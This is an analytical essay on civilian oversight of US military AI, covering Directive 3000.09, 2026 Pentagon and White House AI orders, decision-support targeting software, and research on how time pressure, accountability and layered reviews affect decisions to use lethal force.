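# Civilian oversight and institutional accountability for military AI

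## Who decides about military AI, and where checks can act

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, find targets, plan attacks, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. In the United States, many people can intervene before such a system kills anyone, including the president, the defence secretary and his deputies, testers, lawyers, commanders, operators, and the members of Congress who approve the funding. Others can investigate afterwards. An oversight layer is any person, office or body that can question, delay, change or stop a decision, or investigate it later. Most of these layers are inside the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

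### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone is an old and simple example. From the early 1990s it could detect, attack and destroy an enemy radar, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. People decide where and when to launch the drone, but they don't choose the particular radar it attacks.

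A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. That group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on orders as well as engineering. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A commander with the authority to change that procedure could move the drone towards a different category without changing the hardware.

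American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrects the common belief that the policy forbids autonomous weapons or requires a "human in the loop". The government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. A 2018 official paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), explains that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon.

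A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions, but does not fire weapons and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine intelligence and manage targets, is one such system. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which analysts ask the software for targets in their area. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each. An analyst picks one, and the software proposes aircraft and munitions for the strike.

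Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not apply to software that recommends targets. A drone that selects a tank on its own may need approval from some of the most senior officials in the Pentagon, while a program that puts a building at the top of a commander's target list needs no such approval. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that such programs can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. Their survey of publicly known systems lists Project Maven and the Israeli military's Lavender among the command tools already in use. A system's legal category is therefore a poor guide to its influence over who is killed.

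### What civilian control means

Civilian control is the principle that elected leaders and their civilian appointees, not officers, decide military policy and the use of force. It addresses the old problem of how a society can have a military strong enough to protect it and obedient enough not to threaten it. In *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) calls this problem the central concern of civil-military relations theory.

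In the United States, orders run from the president to the secretary of defence and then to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct forces in a region or for a particular function. The Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021) notes that the president and the secretary are the only civilians in that chain. Only the president is elected, but the secretary needs the Senate's consent to take office.

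War on the Rocks' *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter from eight former defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes civilian control as shared by all three branches of government. Congress declares war, funds the forces and can compel testimony, with narrow exceptions. The Senate confirms promotions to major and above. Courts can rule an order unlawful, and the military must then refuse it. The signatories say the system is deliberative by design but can move quickly in a crisis.

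They also say that elected and appointed civilians have a "right to be wrong". Officers should be able to warn that a policy is a mistake, but they must carry out the order if it is legal. Civilian control is therefore not the same as restraint. A president who orders the military to field AI weapons sooner, with fewer reviews, is exercising civilian control, and a general who delays carrying out that order in the name of caution may be undermining civilian control. The head of a software company is also a civilian, but no one elected or appointed him to decide how the country fights, so his refusal to sell is a different kind of check from civilian control.

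### One drone, from policy to investigation

Suppose the Pentagon wants a drone that searches a stretch of desert for mobile missile launchers and attacks any that its software recognises.

The earliest decisions are about policy and come before any engineer starts work. The president can press for speed or caution, the secretary writes the department's rules, and Congress can bind both by statute. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, directed agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. By law, the secretary must report any change to the directive to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, and explain it.

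Checks can also act when the military buys a drone. Congress can withhold the money, and the manufacturer can refuse to sell or try to attach conditions on use. A programme manager inside the Pentagon chooses the supplier and sets the timetable, but the lines of authority there have been changing. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a "direct reporting" portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A short reporting line leaves fewer people in a position to object, but it also makes it clearer who is at fault when something fails.

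Because this drone would select its own targets, it needs senior review, the extra approval that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a military officer, must all approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research in the second review. Lawyers also check at both points whether the weapon complies with domestic law and the law of war. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need."

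Most testing happens between the two approvals. The military service developing the drone runs the trials. For major programmes, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves the operational test plans and judges whether the results meet the standard. A tester can insist on a more realistic trial or report that the software confuses launchers with fuel trucks, but the approving officials decide whether to field the drone anyway or send it back.

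Once in service, the drone comes under a combatant commander, who must use it in line with its design, testing and approval. Suppose decision-support software flags a likely launcher site close to a village. The analyst can reject the recommendation, and the military lawyer can object. The commander can refuse the strike, wait, or choose another weapon. If the designers gave the operator a way to intervene after launch, the operator can call the drone off. The president or the secretary can forbid strikes in that area altogether.

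If the drone hits a farm lorry and kills the people in it, the command can hold its own inquiry. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, can investigate and report to the secretary and to Congress. Committees can summon witnesses, and in some cases a court may rule on whether the policy was lawful. These checks act after the deaths, but between them they can get the software changed, the funding cut or the rules rewritten before the next strike.

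These many layers of review may provide less independent oversight than their number suggests. A check is independent if the people doing it use different information from those they check, or answer to different superiors. The under secretaries who review the drone report to the secretary, who may have set its deadline. An analyst and a commander reading the same screen rely on the same information, however many people sign the form. Congress and the courts don't answer to the secretary, but they usually see the drone late, and much of their information about it comes from the Pentagon.

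### Permission beforehand and an account afterwards

Some checks come before a decision, such as senior review, in which someone must agree, or at least have the chance to object, before a weapon goes into service or a strike goes ahead. Others come afterwards, such as a congressional hearing on a bad strike, where those responsible must explain what happened and may face consequences.

Requiring prior permission takes time in every case, including those where it would be granted anyway. An inquiry afterwards does not delay the strike, but it protects civilians in later strikes only if commanders expect an inquiry and it leads to some change. Notice to Congress falls awkwardly between the two. Since the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service. The notice tells members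 that officials skipped a review, but does not by itself stop the weapon.

Accountability after an attack also depends on what people decided and recorded beforehand. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks and break the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to close similar gaps for decision-support systems by naming one accountable person for each engagement and keeping logs that a human investigator can read.

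For this reason, official promises of accountability need close reading. The White House's June memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken strikes. The 2023 directive is broader and keeps Pentagon personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

### Seconds in combat, months in Washington

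People who defend or attack fast decisions about military AI often have different clocks in mind.

When missiles are closing on a ship, a sailor may have only seconds, too few to select each one by hand. Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. People therefore have to exercise judgment about those weapons earlier, during design, testing and training. Targeting on land more often allows minutes. In the example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks the software for options using only the aircraft already overhead. It offers one, with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian damage. The analyst, the commander and the lawyer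 must now weigh the greater risk to bystanders against the chance that the target escapes, with little time to verify the figures. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

Politics and rivalry set the other timetable, which runs over months. In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy under Hegseth's name that describes military AI as a race. It requires first demonstrations of seven leading projects within six months and calls for the newest commercial models to reach soldiers within 30 days of public release. Officials rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact and report on them monthly. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has since described obstacles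 in testing and contracting as "operational risks".

The newest example is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters for the military's drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent. Officials had until 4 December to send out guidance, until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers, and until 7 January to nominate a commander. The command is to start work by October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not pass. It is not yet clear how far that delegation would go in practice.

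Fielding military AI quickly also has a serious justification, because falling behind a rival endangers soldiers, and the January strategy states that moving too slowly is the greater risk. But a secretary can move a six-month deadline, while a ship's crew has only the time the enemy's attack allows, so the need for split-second missile defence does not justify shortening a test programme. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty can also add to the pressure for speed, because policymakers who cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate them to avoid under-investing.

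Pressure to shorten testing can worsen the time pressure on operators. A targeting model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and testers might discover this in a longer trial. If officials cut the trial short, the first person able to notice the problem is an operator with a minute to decide.

The argument to be tested is that weaker oversight of military AI shortens deliberation, narrows the range of views leaders hear and makes them more willing to take risks. Those who want fewer and faster checks reply that many layers of oversight add delay without improving judgment, and that people also die because of delay. Showing that elected leaders are firmly in command would not settle the dispute, because they can have full control of a process in which people no longer question decisions.

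## The argument that weaker oversight makes decisions faster, narrower and riskier

The argument is that weaker oversight leads officials to deliberate for less time, hear from a narrower range of people and accept more risk. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, makes a version of all three claims in Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*. She argues that when software quickly produces confident, ranked recommendations, disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent, even if a person still signs every order. She proposes deliberate friction, such as fixed delays before high-risk decisions and independent teams that try to find faults in a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Her essay does not test these claims empirically. The relevant evidence comes mostly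 from laboratory experiments, histories of presidential decisions and theories of how civilians control generals, and little of it concerns AI.

### Time to think

*The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reports three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers. The experiments examined three common errors: giving too much weight to whatever one learns first, judging people by ethnic stereotype, and staying too close to a number one has just seen. Kruglanski and Freund thought that all three came from "epistemic freezing", in which people settle on a judgement and stop noticing alternatives and contrary evidence. They predicted more freezing under time pressure, and less when people feared that someone would evaluate their judgement and find it wrong. Three later experiments, in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*,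 supported the earlier findings. One varied both the time pressure and how much a mistake would harm the person being judged.

Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to matter more for people who feared evaluation than for others. That makes sense because someone with no reason to look for mistakes won't use extra time to look for them. If the same is true of officials, a department that keeps a weapons review but halves the time for it could lose much of the review's benefit.

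Haste may also affect judgement after the deadline has passed. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) describes a need for closure, a desire for a definite answer that varies between people and that circumstances can strengthen. People who feel this need want to reach an answer quickly and then tend to hold on to it. An analyst who hurriedly labels a lorry as a missile launcher may still see a launcher an hour later, when there is time to look again.

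However, fear of evaluation does not always improve thinking. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when having to answer for a judgement reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, interviewed Tetlock, a psychologist, who said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

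According to Tetlock, the useful kind of accountability is hard to arrange. People must expect to explain themselves before they have made up their minds. They must respect the audience without knowing what it wants to hear, and they must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. But when people have to answer for something irreversible, they tend to put most of their effort into showing why they were right and their critics wrong, and their views harden. Tetlock's example was Lyndon Johnson during the Vietnam War.

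These conditions favour some Pentagon checks over others. Senior review under Directive 3000.09 begins before formal development, when officials can still change course. But if the secretary has already announced when the weapon will reach the troops, the reviewers know what their audience wants. An inquiry after a bad strike is unlikely to improve the thinking of the people under investigation, who cannot undo the strike, but it can still make the next commander more careful.

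Experiments on accountability have had mixed results, even where the set-up looked favourable. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes studies in which accountability made undergraduates rely less on first impressions and professional accountants rely less on mental shortcuts. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that accountability did not improve people's moral judgements, whether they had to answer for their reasoning or for the result. Abolishing a review whose outcome everyone already knew would therefore save time with little loss of careful thought, though abolishing an early review with an open outcome would probably lose a good deal of it.

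### Who gets heard

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system for widening the range of advice that presidents hear. He wanted the president to organise a debate between advocates for competing options, with a neutral manager to make sure that weak voices got a hearing, because he did not trust rivalry between agencies to produce a fair debate by itself. He set demanding conditions. The advocates needed roughly comparable information, staff and influence, the president had to take part, and there had to be enough time for the argument.

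A weapons review can easily fail George's test even when every office takes part. The programme's managers can draw on the engineers, the test data and the contractor, while a lawyer with doubts may have only a summary that those managers wrote. Shortening the review makes this imbalance worse, because the side with less information needs more time to work out what to ask.

Much also depends on whether the leader has revealed a preference. In *Accountability*, Tetlock assumes that people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. Some adjust their views without realising it. Others deliberately move towards the boss's opinion and "snap back" once the boss has gone, as Tetlock told Beck. Rank can have the same effect when the stakes are high. *Making better decisions in groups* cites plane crashes and surgical errors in which junior people kept valid concerns to themselves,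 or raised them to indifferent senior colleagues.

Including more offices in a decision can also produce stalemate. In an article on how people cope with accountability, Tetlock cites evidence that negotiators who must justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise. Officials from the Army, the Joint Staff and the general counsel's office may each repeat a position their superiors fixed in advance. The secretary would then hear a wide range of views from officials who were not free to change them.

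The best-known account of narrow advice is *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), by the psychologist Irving Janis. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. His central case was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that John F. Kennedy approved in 1961. He described doubters who stayed silent and "mindguards" who shielded the group from unwelcome information. He contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis the following year, when Kennedy and many of the same advisers argued more openly and did better.

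Critics have found serious weaknesses in this theory. Janis chose famous disasters and then looked for faults in the discussions before them, although a good discussion can also precede a disaster. Laboratory tests gave mixed support, especially for his claim that close-knit groups are the most vulnerable. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller made several of these points in a 1993 reappraisal. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used newer historical records to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs better than group pressure did. He made a similar argument about Johnson and Vietnam.

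If Kramer is right, adding advisers would not have been enough, because the president had political reasons to go ahead whatever they told him. That leaves a narrower lesson than Janis's theory. A small team that includes a real opponent of the plan can hear more objections than a large one whose members all know what answer the secretary wants. Cutting reviewers does the most harm when it removes people who report to someone other than the official making the decision.

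Independence has drawbacks, though. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, considered how much freedom intelligence analysts should have from politicians. Analysts who depend completely on political approval may become sycophants, but if they had the security of tenured professors, they might ignore urgent requests and start to write only for each other. Similarly, if no programme manager can hurry a weapons tester, the tester can report bad news safely but can also spend another year on a trial whose results would change no one's decision.

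### What people will risk

The claim about risk depends on people behaving differently when someone is watching. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) offers a reason why they would in the armed forces. Its model, borrowed from economics, treats civilian leaders as employers and officers as employees, who may or may not do the job as asked. Feaver calls doing it "working" and failing to do it "shirking". An officer who stalls, leaks to a newspaper or exaggerates the cost of a mission he dislikes is shirking, even if he isn't lazy.

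Officers in this model obey when defiance does not pay. In its simplest form, an officer complies if

b < q × c

where b is what the officer gains by defying an instruction, q is the chance that civilians find out, and c is the penalty the officer expects if they do. Take some invented numbers. Skipping a required test gains a programme manager 10 points, getting caught costs 50, and the chance of detection is 30%. The expected penalty is 15, so the manager runs the test. If budget cuts to the inspectors reduce the chance of detection to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 5, and the manager skips it.

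Feaver's main addition to the economists' version is that punishment isn't automatic. If civilians let off half the offenders they catch, the expected penalty at the original 30% detection rate is 7.5, and the test is again skipped. A department can therefore undermine a rule by ignoring the findings of the office that enforces it, even if the office stays open.

*Agency Theory*, an assessment of the model for African democracies, lists the model's tools for monitoring and punishing the military. Civilians can use what Feaver calls "police patrols", such as audits, mandatory reports and investigative hearings, or rely on "fire alarms", meaning journalists, think tanks and rival services with their own reasons to watch. Punishments include budget cuts, forced retirement at a lower rank and military trials.

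*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) recounts how Feaver applied the model to American history. Harry Truman, an unpopular president, dismissed Douglas MacArthur, a popular general, and for decades afterwards officers expected punishment if they defied civilians. In the 1990s civilians monitored the military closely, but officers thought Bill Clinton was unlikely to punish them, and defiance increased. Both periods fit the model, though they differed in other ways, including a wider gap in the 1990s between what civilians and officers wanted. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines when presidents punish officers, using the cases of MacArthur and of Colin Powell, who resisted Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

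Feaver's model explains obedience rather than caution. When the secretary wants speed, a tester who insists on a longer trial counts as shirking, so closer monitoring and harsher penalties would increase risk. The Pentagon's monthly reports on the speed and impact of its AI projects are this kind of monitoring. The model supports the case for oversight only if someone with the power to punish also wants to catch dangerous shortcuts. That could be a cautious secretary or a congressional committee that controls the money.

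Heavy monitoring can also affect the advice that civilians receive. Owens defended Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's right to challenge his generals, but warned that officers had come to believe he wanted "yes-men", which was "a recipe for disaster". *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) predicts that as new technology lets civilians watch operations more closely and officers lose autonomy, the two sides will also bargain more, usually tacitly, over the resources the president commits to a crisis.

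*Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* (Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues, 2022) reports a pair of experiments on hypothetical decisions to kill. The researchers gave 73 Jewish-Israeli students eight short scenarios based on real events during a wave of Palestinian knife attacks. Most were ambiguous, and the students had to decide whether to shoot the suspect with intent to kill. The experimenter told some students that another researcher would interview them about their reasons, and promised the others anonymity. Those who expected an interview chose to shoot less often. On the study's main measure of caution, the effect was clear only among students who had predicted that they would feel little shame if Israelis accidentally killed civilians.

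The researchers then recruited 157 Israeli soldiers, most of them on trains to their bases. Some wrote about military debriefings they had been through, and the rest wrote about physical exercise. Writing about debriefings seemed to make soldiers who expected little shame more cautious, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Soldiers who expected a lot of shame were slightly less cautious after writing about debriefings, which may have been chance. Remembering a past debriefing is also a weak substitute for knowing that one is coming.

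The soldiers were hearing contradictory messages from their superiors. A government minister had said that attackers should know they would probably not survive, while the chief of the general staff said he did not want a soldier to empty a magazine into a girl holding scissors. Soldiers have a reason to wait if they expect to answer to the chief of staff, but may have a reason to fire if they expect to answer to the minister.

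The study measured caution rather than accuracy, since seven of the eight scenarios counted any decision to shoot as a mistake. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate why the difference matters with three equally skilled analysts who must say which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on slight evidence, one waits for strong evidence, and one treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The first misses few real programmes but accuses many innocent countries, and the second does the reverse. Unless accountability improves the analysts' skill or information, it can only change which mistakes they make.

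Officials who select targets must weigh the risk of killing civilians by mistake against the risk of letting an attacker escape. Strong oversight of civilian deaths is likely to make them accept more escapes, while superiors who hold them accountable only for missed targets are likely to make them accept more civilian deaths. Weakening oversight therefore makes decisions riskier for the people it had protected. But Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people avoid risk and ambiguity indiscriminately. A commander who does that can endanger his own troops.

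### How many errors get past several checks

When several people review the same decision, the number of errors that survive depends on how many each reviewer catches and on whether they miss the same ones. If a proportion p of decisions is wrong at the start, and each of n independent checks catches a proportion d of the errors that reach it, the proportion of all decisions that are wrong and still get through is

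p × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

or, in shorter notation, p × ∏(1 − dᵢ).

Suppose analysts nominate 1,000 targets and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. Three people then check each target, and each catches 60% of the remaining errors. These numbers are invented only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Invented case | Calculation | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 20 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 1.3 |
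| Two independent checks | 20 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Three hurried checks that each catch 30% | 20 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Three checks that share one faulty source | 20 × 0.4 | 8 |

Removing a check more than doubles the number of errors that pass, but haste and shared information let even more through. In the hurried case, all three people still sign, and twice as many errors pass as with two unhurried reviewers. In the last case, the other two reviewers miss every error the first one misses, so three reviews catch no more than one would. This could happen if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all relied on the same out-of-date entry in a database. A fourth reviewer using that database would catch none of the remaining errors, but one with a separate source who also catches 60% would cut them from 8 to 3.2.

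In practice, checks are usually only partly independent. Automation bias makes them less independent, because people who trust the same recommendation tend to miss the same mistakes.

The formula leaves out the correct targets that reviewers reject by mistake. Suppose each independent check also wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct targets. Two checks would block about 96 of them, and three would block about 140. The third check would therefore prevent roughly two wrong strikes but also stop about 44 justified ones. This does little harm if most of those 44 targets will still be there tomorrow. If they are launchers about to fire on a city, the third check may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

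### When extra layers backfire

The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers work just as hard when others are reviewing the same decision. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned that assumption in a 2004 article about guarding nuclear facilities. He argued that extra guards can reduce security in several ways. One of the new guards may be a traitor, which gives the whole system another way to fail. Each guard may relax because the others are there. And managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

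Sagan's point about carelessness applies to the invented example, where a third reviewer helps only if the others stay alert. If each reviewer relies on the rest and everyone's catch rate drops from 60% to below about 46%, three reviewers let through more errors than two did. His point about overconfidence matters just as much. A command that trusts its three checks might nominate 5,000 targets where it would once have nominated 1,000. With the same error rates, 6.4 wrong targets would now pass, compared with 3.2 with two checks and 1,000 targets.

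The political theorist Dennis Thompson raised a different objection in 1980, which he called the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson thought officials should answer individually for what they contributed, and he rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. An additional signature makes individual responsibility harder to establish if it lets each signer blame another. In terms of Feaver's model, each signer then expects a smaller penalty for carelessness and has less reason to be careful.

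AI gives people more places to shift the blame. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* describes how being able to say "the model suggested it" can make people feel less answerable. The paper is about teachers, but an officer with a ranked target list has the same excuse. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who fit software into an existing organisation. When something goes wrong, others usually blame the design or the user and forget the integrators, who decided what the user would see and how to train them.

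Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, see speed as the main problem. They expect future high-intensity wars to involve huge numbers of sensors and drones, and to require decisions faster than people can make them. One person's short delay would make later decisions out of date, and the delays would add up. Hill and Gerras argue that late decisions may be worse than bad ones.

Hill and Gerras also predict how overloaded people would cope. Some would approve decisions in bundles without knowing what each bundle contained. Others would accept whatever the software recommended, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reached them. The military could still claim that a human was in control when, in practice, the machine was deciding. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They also conclude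 that an AI designed to limit human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person working with an AI.

The account of overload is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that the checks should be removed. If reviewers can handle only 100 targets a day, a commander can instead send them only 100 or give them more staff. Both are often possible when the military is working through a list of buildings, but neither works when it has to keep up with incoming missiles.

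The case against adding layers of review is therefore strongest when the added check comes late and repeats an earlier one, in a fast operation that nobody can slow down. It is weaker when the check adds new information or takes place before the shooting starts.

### Secret programmes and opaque software

Secrecy can weaken checks even when officials leave them all in place. The law professor Ashley Deeks makes this argument in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). Her two black boxes are government secrecy and software whose reasoning people cannot easily inspect.

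Deeks starts with the government's own lawyers, who do much of the work of keeping secret operations legal because courts rarely rule on them. A lawyer can ask a policymaker why he favours a strike, but it is much harder to find out which factors an algorithm weighed or what data a contractor used to train it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood even simpler tools used by the National Security Agency, so it gave a surveillance court a false description of how they worked. As agencies use more AI, Deeks expects power to move from lawyers and policymakers to the engineers who decide what a system should prioritise.

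Secrecy also limits the number of people who can object. Deeks cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She argues that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority to use force if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth. AI reduces that number further, since a useful critic now needs both a security clearance and technical knowledge. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, met many officials who admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Deeks warns that the few who do understand may fall into groupthink about whether to use a system.

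She calls the result "double unaccountability". After a secret drone strike, outsiders often cannot tell whether the military or the CIA carried it out. With AI, they also cannot tell whether the fault lay with the developer, the training data or the person who accepted the recommendation. Freedom-of-information law does not cover the contractors. As one way around the problem, Deeks mentions Volvo's promise to accept responsibility in advance for accidents its self-driving cars cause. Naming one accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would also partly answer Thompson.

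Deeks makes a forecast about institutions and does not count failures that AI has already caused. She wants lawyers, ethicists and military operators to work closely with engineers while a system is being built and tested, a kind of check that would take little time in combat. It is usually too late to ask where the training data came from once a commander sees a recommendation.

Decisions about whether to go to war at all are the hardest to check. Müller and colleagues examine AI that would do the work of senior analysts, setting out likely scenarios and perhaps recommending a course of action. They compare it with codes, which also depend on how people use them. A code can be mathematically sound and still give away secrets if people use it carelessly. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept using the same code word for Midway. American codebreakers sent a false message about a water shortage there,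 and the Japanese response confirmed which island the word meant. A weapons review that examined only the mathematics would have missed this problem.

Leaders may never discover that advice to start a war was bad. If software classifies troop movements as preparation for an attack and the president strikes first, nobody can observe whether the attack would have come. By contrast, a military can discover that its code has been broken when the enemy acts on the messages it reads. Leaders may not even know in advance what they want from the software, beyond good advice.

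That makes it hard to hold anyone to account for the result. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar difficulties in judging intelligence forecasts. A warning can look wrong because leaders acted on it and prevented the danger, and a forecast can come true because the response to it provoked the enemy. The alternative is to judge how people reached a conclusion. The US intelligence agencies' standards already ask analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and consider alternatives. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such rules can become a ritual for impressing superiors, and they recommend experiments that combine judging results with judging how people reached them.

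The right mix of oversight probably differs between identifying targets and starting wars. A military that identifies thousands of vehicles can later count the mistakes and learn which reviewers catch them. Decisions to go to war are too few and too different from one another to provide such a record. For those decisions, overseers have to ask whether anyone with separate information examined the software's advice and had time to object before the president decided.

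## Political leaders who set the pace

The politicians in charge and the people they appoint largely determine how much time anyone has to object to a military AI system. In the United States in 2026, they created much of the pressure for speed. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set deadlines, gave authority over drones to people who report to senior leaders, and told officials to treat delay as a danger in itself. A more cautious secretary could use the same powers to stop a weapon. Parts of Trump and Hegseth's orders also call for caution.

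### The January strategy

The Department of War's AI strategy, issued on 9 January, is a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to the department's leaders and commanders. It names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is about deterrence. The other two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, bring commercial models and AI agents into everyday work.

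Counted from 9 January, the main deadlines were as follows.

| Deadline in 2026 | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 8 February | Each service, command and agency names at least three more AI projects to speed up, and the services and other components hand over catalogues of their data |
| 10 March | Each component submits a plan for hiring AI specialists |
| 9 April | The department's AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of the models it buys |
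| 8 July | AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 9 July | All seven projects have given users a first demonstration |

Some of the strategy's orders make refusing harder than agreeing. An office that agrees to share data with the department's AI office doesn't have to explain why, but one that refuses has to justify itself to the under secretary for research within seven days, and he can take the matter to the deputy secretary.

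Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes data sharing, security approvals for software, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Read literally, this would let it waive Directive 3000.09, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

The items on that list are very different. Hegseth wants offices to accept security approvals that another office has already given, which mostly saves time because a second examination of the same documents probably adds little. A field test produces new information, so waiving it loses evidence.

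Hegseth also tells officials to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the aims its makers or users intend. In office use, it can mean agreement between departments, and Hegseth doesn't make clear which he means. Either way, he ranks the two risks in advance for every project, though a mistake by software that drafts emails does far less harm than one by software that helps choose targets.

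Funding adds to the pressure because it will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. "Mission impact" could include the harm that mistakes cause, but the strategy requires measures of how quickly teams deploy their systems without requiring a separate count of mistakes.

### The president's June memorandum

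The memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and replaces one from the Biden administration. The new memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption and adaptation are about getting the best commercial models from a range of suppliers "without delay" and fitting them to their purpose. Accountability is mainly about speech, surveillance and privacy.

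Assurance is the most cautious of the four. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and a controllable system is one whose operation people can monitor and correct. Besides the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the memorandum orders standard methods for testing AI, a joint strategy for managing its risks, and a test range if Congress provides the money.

Under the timetable, agencies could have faster buying rules before they had methods for testing what they bought. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to revise their buying procedures so that they could bring in the newest models quickly. The test methods were due by the same date, but only to two White House officials, who review them before publication.

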